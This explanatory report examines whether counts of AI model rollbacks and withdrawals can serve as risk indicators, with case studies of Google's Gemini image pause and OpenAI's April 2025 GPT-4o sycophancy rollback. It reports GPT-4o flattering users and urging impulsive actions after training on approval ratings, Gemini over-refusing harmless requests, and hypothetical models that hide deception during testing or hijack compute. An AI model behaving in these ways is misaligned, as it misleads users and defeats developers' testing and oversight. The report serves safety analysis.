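# Model rollbacks and withdrawals as indicators of frontier AI risk

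## What rollbacks, withdrawals and risk indicators are

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes undo a release by restoring an earlier version of a model, switching off a feature, suspending access temporarily or taking a product off the market. This report calls any such step a "reversal" if users already had access when the developer took it. Many reversals are public, which makes counting them attractive to regulators, since few outsiders can see how a developer tests its models. The count would be hard to interpret, however. A developer may reverse a release because it tested too little beforehand, or because it monitors its products closely and corrects mistakes that a competitor would leave in place.

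### The parts of a hosted AI product

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini is a hosted service. The model runs on computers the developer controls, and users send it requests through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API). Other companies use the API to build the model into their own software. The model is a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, defines a "weight" as the strength of one connection between the network's nodes. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, and the file that holds their final values is, for practical purposes, the model.

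Several other layers surround the weights. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer places before the user's input. Filters separately screen requests and answers and block some of them. The surrounding code sends each request to one model or another, connects the model to tools such as web search, and turns features on or off. A developer can change any of these after release. The system prompt can be changed by editing text, while changing the weights requires more training or swapping in a set that the developer saved earlier.

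The layers depend on one another, so undoing a release takes more than restoring an old file. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) (SDLC stands for software development life cycle) treats the whole configuration as the unit of rollback, because an older model may need the search indices and data transformations that went with it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds tool versions, feature settings, routing and the format of stored memory to that configuration, and recommends that developers test the recovery procedure instead of relying on an informal instruction to go back. Restoring the old configuration still won't reverse actions that an AI agent, a system that acts with little supervision, has already taken, such as sending a message or moving money.

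### Ways to undo a release

Four kinds of reversal recur often enough to need their own names:

- In a rollback, the developer replaces a released model or update with an earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT.
- In a feature pause, the developer switches off one function while the rest of the product stays available, as Google did in February 2024 when it stopped Gemini from generating images of people.
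- In a suspension, the developer temporarily removes all access to a released model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, imagine a company that cuts off every user after attackers get past its filters, retrains its detection systems, tests the result and then restores service.
- In a withdrawal, the developer removes a released model or product with no stated plan to restore it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days because it made things up.

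A cancelled launch is not a reversal, because the public has not yet had access to the model. In 2019, for example, OpenAI decided not to release the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of malicious use, but it released the model later that year.

Developers also retire old models on a timetable. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of controls that a provider can apply while a model is in use, reports that OpenAI notifies customers by email and on a public page before it switches a model off. A retirement and a withdrawal can look much the same to a customer. They differ only in the reason, which the developer knows better than anyone outside.

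### Deployment corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed treating all these steps as one toolkit and coined the term "deployment corrections". They assume that tests before release will miss some dangers, because the range of possible uses is too wide to cover and some faults appear only when a model interacts with other systems or determined attackers. A deceptive model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. Other dangers arise only after release, as users and researchers find ways to extend what a model can do, for instance by connecting it to new tools.

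O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible responses into five groups:

- restrictions on users, such as blocking certain people or shutting out everyone except an approved list;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
- restrictions on capabilities or features, such as filtering answers, shortening the text that the model can take in at once, or removing customers' option to retrain it for their own purposes;
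- restrictions on use, such as a ban on high-stakes applications;
- shutdown, which runs from pulling the model off the market to destroying it, and can include a bar on re-release until independent reviewers approve.

Most of these are milder than a rollback, and many would never reach the news. Anyone counting reversals has to decide how minor a reversal to include.

The framework also sets out a four-stage process: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. Much of the work is in preparation, when the developer decides what will trigger a correction, who may order it, and what customers in safety-critical fields will use instead when the model becomes unavailable. In one hypothetical case, a model hijacks requests meant for other copies of itself to gain computing power. The head of the security team shuts it down in the early morning, while the chief executive is asleep, because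 the company's playbook already allows it.

O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons a company might hesitate to pull a model. Doing so can break products that customers have built on it, and the developer risks its reputation, its revenue and possibly a lawsuit while a less careful competitor carries on. Tay and Galactica were easier to pull in this respect because neither had been out long enough for many other products to depend on it. The researchers worry that companies will become less willing to pull models as more software depends on them, so the number of shutdowns could fall even if the models don't improve.

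A later paper, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), includes the same measures in government emergency planning. It follows the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In the response phase, it proposes suspending or restricting access to a critically dangerous model, for the developer's own staff as well as the public. Its real-world example of a company restricting access is Google's Gemini pause, which it classes as comparatively minor. For the recovery phase, it recommends a "blameless postmortem", an investigation of what went wrong that doesn't punish the people involved, arguing that those closest to an incident then speak more honestly about it.

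### Why nobody can recall open weights

Every correction on these lists assumes that the developer controls access to the model. Some developers publish the weights, which lets anyone download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer can delete the original download page but cannot reach the copies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released", that outsiders can strip their safeguards more easily, and that people can use them where nobody is monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly". O'Brien and colleagues call restrictions on such models "largely unenforceable" and add that theft of a closed model's weights would leave its developer in the same position.

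*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper that broadly supports open release, concludes that a developer should not release a model at all if it cannot do so safely. Testing before release has to be sufficient on its own, because no later correction can make up for what it misses. A record of reversals is also nearly meaningless for developers that publish weights, since they may have no reversals simply because they cannot take a released model back.

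### Releasing in steps

Developers of hosted models can limit the damage from a fault by releasing to a small share of users first, a practice called staged rollout. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* describes three common forms. In a shadow deployment, the new model processes real requests but no user sees its answers. In a canary release, the developer sends a small fraction of traffic to the new model and compares quality, speed and cost with the old one. An A/B test gives two groups of users different versions and measures the effect on the business. The paper cites an interview study whose title quotes a practitioner on why this caution is needed: "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production".

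Iterative deployment extends that reasoning from a single update to a whole series of models. OpenAI is its best-known proponent. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company explains that it was cautious over GPT-2 because it once expected advanced AI to arrive in a single jump. It now expects a continuous series of gradually more useful systems, and it releases them in steps to "enrich our understanding of safety and misuse, give society time to adapt to changes" and bring the benefits to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model in limited internal use that failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and said the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

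The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. If that is right, some faults will appear only once the model is in use, whatever the developer does beforehand.

The main objection is that learning from use works only when the failures do tolerable harm. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who obtains the design of a dangerous pathogen from a model and circulates it widely. Blocking that user's account afterwards does not contain the incident, though it may help to prevent another. Speed can be as much of a problem as severity. In 2012, a fault in trading software at the firm Knight Capital cost it $440 million in under an hour. Slower harms can also outlast the model. *AI Debris* (2026) points to biased decisions and to working routines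 that still depend on a system after its owner has removed it.

Competition strengthens the objection. A developer in a hurry may play down risks before release because it expects to fix them later, which O'Brien and colleagues call "undue reliance on deployment corrections". They leave open how often this happens, since they found reports of companies both delaying models for safety tests and rushing them out. The case for iterative deployment seems strongest for faults that are mild, visible and quick to undo, such as a chatbot's irritating manner, and much weaker for faults that could do permanent harm within a week.

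### Risk indicators

A risk indicator is a number that an organisation reports regularly and that prompts closer inspection when it crosses a set threshold. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for a risk, from key control indicators, which are proxies for how well the safeguards work. The two are paired, so that if a model's score on a set of hacking tasks passes a certain level, for instance, its safeguards must block a certain share of attacks. AI companies have few such numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' safety policies, scored eight of them at 10% or less on quantitative thresholds and found vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift" instead.

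The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses risk indicators to oversee nuclear power plants. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, described in *ROP Framework*, plant operators report a set of figures every quarter, including unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. The NRC publishes the figures and gives each a colour. Green means performance is within the expected range. White means it is outside that range but still meets the safety objectives, yellow means a minimal reduction in the safety margin, and red means a significant reduction. The NRC's *Inspection Manual* links the colours to the regulator's response, from no extra oversight at green to specific action once a figure passes from white to yellow. NRC staff set no upper thresholds for some indicators because they could not link the figures directly to data on risk.

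Crossing a threshold usually leads to an inspection rather than a fine. The NRC once relied more on fines, but they often arrived long after the violation and cost operators much less than the repairs did. It now generally reserves them for conduct such as wilful misreporting or discrimination against workers who raise safety concerns. Inspections are also needed because an indicator is only a proxy, and a high figure may reflect bad luck or unusually honest reporting. Operators also supply the data, so fining them for high figures would reward them for reporting low ones. Even without such fines, NRC inspectors check the figures for accuracy.

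Safety specialists divide indicators into leading and lagging ones. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a leading indicator as a routine check that people are carrying out a critical activity as intended, such as inspecting equipment on schedule. A lagging indicator records events in which a safety outcome failed, including events that hurt no one but exposed a weakness in an important control. HSE recommends one indicator of each type for every critical control, because finding a weakness through a major accident is "too late and too costly". The Baker panel, which examined safety at the oil company BP, similarly called it "ill-advised" to rely exclusively or predominantly on lagging indicators (quoted in Hopkins, 2009).

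### Two readings of a reversal

A reversal is a lagging indicator of pre-release assurance (the tests, reviews and approvals that are supposed to show that a model is fit to release), because the defect got past them. It is also evidence that the developer's monitoring and correction worked, because someone noticed the defect and acted on it. OpenAI's account of its internal model supports both readings, since the tests missed the failures and the company caught them before restoring access.

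A robotics experiment shows how a count of rollbacks can mislead. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), researchers introduced deliberately harmful updates into a robot's software, three in each of four runs. A check before deployment rejected all twelve. In a separate arm, the system accepted every update and restored the previous version whenever performance dropped more than 15% below its recent level. This reversed all three harmful updates in three of the runs but none in the fourth, where the damage stayed within the 15% margin. One small study of robots is not evidence about AI companies, but the same counting problem applies to them. A regulator counting rollbacks in the second arm would have ranked the fourth run as the cleanest, although it was the only one in which every harmful update stayed in service. The runs with the check before deployment would also have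 shown no rollbacks, because the harmful updates were never deployed.

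## What a count of reversals can measure

The researchers in the robot experiment knew how many harmful updates they had introduced. A regulator counting an AI developer's reversals has no such figure and must guess at the number of defective releases from the few that the developer undid. A simple model, which is this report's own, shows what that guess depends on:

R = N × p × d × w

R is the expected number of reversals in a year. N is the number of releases, p is the share of them with a serious defect, d is the chance that the developer detects such a defect, and w is the chance that it then reverses the release.

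The model treats all releases alike, allows each at most one serious defect, and assumes that any detection and reversal happen within the year. It assumes the developer can withdraw any release, which rules out open weights, and never reverses a sound one by mistake. Real developers will sometimes act on a false alarm, and the worst defects are probably easier to notice than the average one. Even in a more detailed model, R would rise with worse testing (a higher p) and with better monitoring or correction (a higher d or w).

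### Two developers with the same count

Suppose that two developers each make 20 releases a year. The figures are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Releases (N) | 20 | 20 |
| Share with a serious defect (p) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Chance of detection (d) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of reversal after detection (w) | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Expected defective releases | 2 | 6 |
| Expected detected defects | 1.8 | 3.6 |
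| Expected reversals (R) | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Defective releases left in place | 0.38 | 4.38 |

B releases three times as many defective models as A, notices a smaller share of them, and acts on fewer than half of those it notices. A and B still have the same expected count of reversals, but B leaves more than eleven times as many defective models in service.

The count is no better at tracking improvement. If B tested more thoroughly and halved p to 0.15, its expected reversals would fall to 0.81. If B became as willing as A to act on known defects, they would rise to 3.24. Both changes would help users, because the number of defective releases left in place would drop to 2.19 in the first case and 2.76 in the second. But a regulator watching only the count would see the first change as progress and the second as decline.

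The most useful extra data for telling A and B apart is probably the developer's internal log of serious defects, including those it decided to tolerate. Over several years, B's log would list about 3.6 defects a year against 1.62 reversals, which gives a w of 0.45. A's log would list 1.8 defects a year against the same 1.62 reversals, which gives a w of 0.9.

The log can't separate p from d, because a short list of defects may mean either good testing or poor monitoring. The regulator needs outside testers to separate them. They could examine a random sample of releases to estimate p directly, then check how many of the defects they found were already in the developer's log. If they found ten defects in B's releases and the log already contained six, d would be about 0.6. This estimate of d will be too high if some defects are so subtle that both the testers and the developer miss them.

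### Looking harder finds more

Hospital statistics give an idea of how much detection alone can change a count. Patients sometimes develop blood clots in their veins after surgery, and US hospitals publish the rate as a measure of quality. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) analysed nearly 955,000 surgical discharges from 2,786 hospitals. The clot rate, adjusted for patients' risk, was 5.0 per 1,000 discharges in the quarter of hospitals that scanned least for clots (32 scans per 1,000 discharges) and 13.5 in the quarter that scanned most (167 scans). Hospitals with more accreditations and other marks of quality gave preventive treatment more often, yet had higher clot rates.

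Some of that gap may come from differences between patients that the risk adjustment missed. But *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of research on a different group of patients, reports a similar pattern. Doctors found clots in 5.5% of patients when they scanned only for a clinical reason, and in 20.7% in a single study that scanned patients twice a week. The review adds that routine scanning finds more clots in the veins without reducing the number that reach the lungs, so it is unclear how many of the extra clots mattered. An AI developer that improves its monitoring should likewise expect to record more defects, some of them trivial.

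England's hospitals also report safety incidents of every kind to a national database, and the regulator has used their reporting rates to assess them. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, found no significant association between a hospital's overall reporting rate and its mortality or patient satisfaction. Rates were somewhat higher where staff said their hospital encouraged reporting, and somewhat lower where staff said it punished the people involved in incidents. The researchers recommend against using the rates to assess hospital safety.

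### The problem of small numbers

Even if all developers had the same d and w, so that the count did reflect how their testing differed, chance would still obscure differences in testing because reversals are rare.

The Poisson distribution describes how often rare, independent events occur in a fixed period. If a developer expects λ reversals a year, the chance of exactly k is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!. A developer that expects two has a 13.5% chance of none, 27.1% of one, 27.1% of two, 18.0% of three, and about 14% of four or more. A developer that expects four has about a 24% chance of two or fewer.

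A ranking based on one year's figures would therefore often be wrong. In about 27% of years, the developer expecting 4 reversals will have no more of them than the developer expecting 2. An annual threshold would be no more reliable. If a regulator investigated every developer with four or more reversals in a year, and ten developers each expected 2, at least one would be investigated by chance alone in 79% of years. A developer expecting 4 would escape investigation in 43% of years. Real counts probably vary more than this because reversals aren't fully independent. For example, one faulty filter may force a developer to pull several products at once.

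Health statisticians have the same trouble with rare causes of death. In *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues measure the random variation in a count by its relative standard error, which is one divided by the square root of the count. It is about 22% for 20 deaths and would be 71% for 2 reversals. For data up to 2022, the US National Center for Health Statistics withheld any death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths, a limit that Kochanek and colleagues call "convenient, if somewhat arbitrary". The center has since moved to a test based on the width of the confidence interval. A developer with two reversals a year would need a decade to reach 20, and by then it would have replaced its models and most of its tests.

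A clean record is weak evidence too. For a count of zero, the Washington State Department of Health uses a 95% confidence interval with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 3 divided by the number of people or cases observed. For a developer with no reversals in 20 releases, the upper limit is 0.15 per release, or three a year, which is nearly twice what A and B expect.

*Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) examines this problem in a real scheme for judging performance, the death rates that England's National Health Service had begun publishing for individual surgeons. For colon cancer surgery, the national death rate was 3% and the typical surgeon had done 55 operations in three years. At that number, the published figures would flag only about 20 in 100 surgeons whose true death rate was three times the national one. Flagging 90 in 100 would require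 more than 200 operations per surgeon. Across the six procedures in the study, all but one surgeon had received an acceptable rating, and the paper concludes that such a rating is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance. AI developers make far fewer major releases than surgeons do operations.

### Choosing a denominator

Developers that release more tend to reverse more, so a fair comparison needs a rate. The obvious choice is reversals per release, but there is no agreed definition of a release. For OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025, the rate ranges from 12.5% to 100% depending on the definition. Counting by major version gives 100%, because GPT-4o was a single model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates since the model's launch, which gives 20%. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list six dated updates to the model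 up to and including the one that OpenAI rolled back, which gives 17%. Adding the entries that introduced scheduled tasks and a writing tool called canvas brings the total to eight and the rate to 12.5%.

Developers also decide how much to put into each update. Suppose that each of ten small changes has a 2% chance of a serious defect. If a developer ships them one at a time, each release has a 2% chance of containing a defect. If it ships them together, the single release has an 18% chance of containing at least one. Splitting the update therefore cuts the rate of defective releases about ninefold, although users receive the same ten changes and nearly the same expected number of defects.

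OpenAI tests many minor adjustments separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates the result. Combining them can create new faults. OpenAI suspected that changes that had looked beneficial individually had together caused the April 2025 problem.

Developers can have a good reason to split changes into smaller ones. DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, recommends small changes because they are easier to recover from when something fails. Its "change fail rate" is the closest measure in ordinary software to a reversal indicator. Harvey, in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, defines it as the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, often a rollback or a quick repair (a hotfix). DORA designed the measure to help a team improve its own work. Harvey advises applying it to one application at a time and warns that comparing very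 different applications, such as a mobile app and a mainframe system, can mislead. A regulator who compared a general chatbot with a specialised coding agent would run a similar risk.

Another option is to divide by user-days, the number of users multiplied by the days each used the product. This resembles the NRC's hourly rate of unplanned shutdowns, but a reactor can shut down in any hour it runs, whereas a developer introduces defects when it changes something. If two developers each reverse two releases a year and one has a hundred times as many user-days, its rate will be a hundred times lower, though its testing may be no better. User-days are better for measuring how many people a defective release reached and for how long.

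Major versions are the easiest unit for outsiders to count, but the developer decides what counts as one. There are also few of them, which worsens the small-number problem. Reversals per release seems the least bad choice for judging pre-release assurance, if the regulator defines a release and publishes the number of releases beside the rate.

### Corrections that leave no trace

Any public count also misses corrections that the developer doesn't announce. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced how long its GPT-5.2 Thinking model spent on a question at two settings, and by mistake did the same at a third, called Extended. It restored the Extended setting on February 4. The release notes record both the mistake and the repair under the February date, with no separate January entry. If OpenAI had left out the February entry too, outsiders would have had little evidence beyond a sense that the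 answers had become worse.

Changes to the model itself can be just as hard to see. Programmers could use the name "chatgpt-4o-latest" to request whichever version of GPT-4o was then running in ChatGPT. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, considered it risky to build on because the model behind the name tended to change without warning. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not proactively announced the April 2025 update, which it had expected to be "fairly subtle".

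A developer can also fix a fault without reverting to an earlier version. OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o problem by editing the system prompt late on a Sunday night, and it began the full rollback the next day. If the edit had been enough, OpenAI might not have rolled the model back. In March 2026, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…". That fault was minor, but a developer could repair a serious one the same way. DORA's measure would include an urgent repair of this kind, but a count of reversals would not. An outside observer can't distinguish a developer that repairs faults quietly from one with a low w.

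### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

All these problems exist before anyone has a reason to manipulate the figure. Two well-known principles concern what happens afterwards.

The British economist Charles Goodhart put forward Goodhart's law at a conference in Sydney in 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart (2018) recalls it as a humorous, throwaway line. He had noticed that in the early 1970s the relationships economists used to predict the money supply broke down most severely for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law is about real regularities, not statistical flukes. These regularities hold under the institutions in place when the data were collected and may fail when those institutions change. No regulator has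 scored reversals so far. Even if past reversals turned out to track the quality of testing, that relationship might not hold once a regulator started scoring them.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar law in the 1970s while studying how governments evaluate social programmes. The more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Some forces raised it by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which corrupted only the statistic. Others offered burglars lighter sentences for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, which led some to admit to crimes they probably hadn't committed.

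An AI developer can fix a model without announcing it, which keeps the reversal out of the count, like an unrecorded complaint. A developer may also leave a defective model in service because reversing it would add to the count. This is the counterpart of the false confession, and it is the more serious danger because it harms users as well as the data.

The easiest term for a developer to manipulate is w. Lowering p takes better tests and longer delays before release. A developer could easily lower d by monitoring less, but it would then miss faults that drive customers away, and users or journalists might find them anyway. Lowering w takes only a decision not to act. If B cut its w from 0.45 to 0.20, its expected reversals would fall from 1.62 to 0.72, while the expected number of defective releases left in place would rise from 4.38 to 5.28. To get the same fall in reversals by making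 fewer defective releases, it would have to reduce p from 0.30 to about 0.13. The temptation to lower w is probably strongest for defects that only the developer knows about, because leaving a well-known defect in place also hurts the developer. Nuclear regulation and studies of product recalls offer some evidence on whether penalties lower w in practice.

A regulator that used reversals per release instead of a raw count would give developers a second easy way to lower their figure, which is to split updates into more releases. Harvey suggests that software teams track several measures that are in some tension, so that gaming one shows up in another. The natural measure to pair with reversals is the number of known serious defects still in service, which rises whenever a developer declines to act on one.

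## Two reversals explained by their developers: Gemini images and GPT-4o

A count of reversals combines testing, monitoring and willingness to correct into one number, but the history of a single reversal can sometimes separate them. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people, and OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update. Each company published an explanation within days, and journalists later reported what employees had told them. Each reversal would add one to a count, but the evidence about what each company knew before release is quite different.

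### Gemini's images of people

Google gave its Gemini chatbot an image generator at the start of February 2024. On February 21, X users began posting pictures in which Gemini showed the US Founding Fathers as people of colour. Elon Musk and other critics joined in, and the next morning Google announced that Gemini would stop making pictures of people until it had an improved version (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

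Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the failure a day after the pause in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He identified two faults. The first was that Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range is plainly wrong, such as those that name a historical setting or a specific type of person. Google had done this tuning because it has users all over the world and did not want a request for "football players" or "someone walking a dog" to produce people of only one ethnicity.

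The second fault, Raghavan writes, was that the model became far more cautious over time than Google had intended and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Gemini often did not fulfill requests for images of white people, which led critics to accuse Google of anti-white bias.

Raghavan does not say whether the model became more cautious before or after launch. If the change came before, ordinary testing of the finished product should have revealed it. If it came after, perhaps because Google kept adjusting the feature, pre-release tests could not have caught it, and the failure was in monitoring.

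The first fault is easier to trace because it could have been found before release. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, blamed the episode mostly on "not thorough testing", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*. SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024) relays a Bloomberg report that the feature went through several internal reviews, though Google did not test all the ways it might give unexpected results. No developer could test them all, so it matters whether the missed cases were obscure.

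According to an NPR report carried by WKYU (2024), Gemini blocked requests for Nazis but produced a picture for "1940s German soldier". Yash Sheth, a former Google engineer, says in the report that Google tests its products extensively on its own staff, who are "in the same bubble". A few dozen outside testers, asked to make pictures for a school history project, would probably have found the fault in an afternoon.

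The published evidence suggests that outsiders detected the defect, rather than Google's own monitoring. The feature had been public for nearly three weeks when the complaints spread, and Raghavan thanks users for their feedback without mentioning any earlier internal alarm, though Google may have had one and left it out.

Google's next steps support reading the reversal as a healthy readiness to correct mistakes. It switched the function off about a day after complaints surged, before it had a fix, and kept it off when the repair ran late. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had suggested that images of people could return within a few weeks, but they took about six months. A company that cared only about ending the bad publicity could have blocked the most embarrassing requests and restored the rest.

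Google's speed, however, is little guide to how it handles a fault that only its own engineers have seen. By the time Google acted, the pictures were all over social media, and leaving the feature on would have produced more of them every hour. The feature was also only three weeks old, so few businesses can have depended on it, and pausing it did little harm by the standards that O'Brien and colleagues describe. The episode shows that Google will reverse quickly when a fault is notorious and the feature is new.

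Google brought back images of people in August 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, all users would get Imagen 3, but at first only paying subscribers to Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise would be able to generate images of people, through an early-access version in English. Gemini still would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, or any pictures of minors.

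The staged return is consistent with Google having learned something. In February, Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, had promised staff improved launch processes and "robust evals and red-teaming" (attacking one's own product to find its faults), and Raghavan had promised extensive testing. The August announcement mentions better evaluation sets and red-teaming exercises but gives no results, so readers cannot tell whether the new tests covered the kinds of request that had gone wrong.

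### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because of sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. The updated model flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledges that, more seriously, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

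The main events took less than a week:

- On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT users, and it finished the next day.
- Over the weekend, staff watched early usage and feedback, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as they expected.
- Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
- On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults along the way.

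ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation. OpenAI has not said how many of them used the update. The update's flattery went unrestrained for about two and a half days after the release was complete.

The problem arose in reinforcement learning, a stage that follows a model's initial training on text. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much weight each one gets. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

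An example with invented figures shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Each answer's total reward is a weighted average of its two scores.

| Weight on user ratings | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
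| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once the weight on user ratings passes about 0.29. If two teams each shifted 0.2 of the weight towards signals that favour agreeable answers, either change would look harmless when tested alone, but together they would train the model to flatter. OpenAI suspected an interaction of this kind.

### Why the tests looked good

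Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of prompts, covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for faults such as hallucination (making things up) and deception, but had used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. None of its pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy.

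That gap is hard to excuse because OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged sycophancy and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add that a researcher had described the danger in 2021 and that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

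OpenAI's A/B test was favourable too. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. But such a test measures thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved, so the result was evidence only that the training had worked as designed.

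Post-release monitoring had a similar gap. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company received loud complaints about silly flattery within days, but people whom the same flattery had drawn into delusions were much less likely to complain.

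### The warning before launch

One check picked up the problem before launch. In what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talk to each new model, and some of them reported that the update "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results instead and launched the update. A week later, it said that decision was wrong.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version.

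Both accounts could be true if the testers discussed the fault informally but never recorded it as a finding. OpenAI had a reason to make the warning sound vague, and the employees spoke months later, some anonymously, when lawsuits against the company were under way. The accounts agree on the central fact that people whose job was to judge the model's behaviour expressed doubts, and OpenAI released it because of its metrics.

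When a developer misses a defect because no test looked for it, it can add a test. But another test may not help if its own staff noticed the defect and it released the model anyway, because it already had the information and gave it too little weight. A regulator judging pre-release assurance would probably learn more from one overridden warning than from several years of reversal counts.

This evidence still needs careful interpretation, because outsiders usually hear about testers' warnings only when the launch went badly. Suppose a developer makes 20 updates, two of them seriously defective, and its testers feel uneasy about both. If they also feel uneasy about two sound updates, half of their warnings are right, and ignoring one is reckless. If they feel uneasy about 14 sound updates, only one warning in eight is right, and a developer that heeded them all would release just four of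 the 20 updates. OpenAI has not published how often its testers raise doubts, or how often updates launched despite those doubts turned out well.

The missing rate does not fully excuse the decision, though. OpenAI could have known before launch that the A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so the test could not settle whether the testers were right. Willison compares OpenAI's explanation to a good postmortem of a service outage. He thinks the company's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the hands-on checks.

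Nobody has published a comparable warning from inside Google. Google's staff may not have objected to Gemini's pictures, or Google may have left their objections out of its explanation. A regulator that compared the two published explanations would find more fault with OpenAI, partly because OpenAI disclosed more.

### What the rollback restored

The GPT-4o reversal is evidence of both failed assurance and fast correction. OpenAI lacked a test for a known fault and then overrode the people who sensed it. It had a first repair in place three days after the rollout began and the old version back about two days later.

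The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. It dated from late March and was called GG internally, while the rejected update was called HH. After the episode, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

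OpenAI also tried to improve the model it kept in use by adjusting its system prompt, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The card acknowledges that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does.

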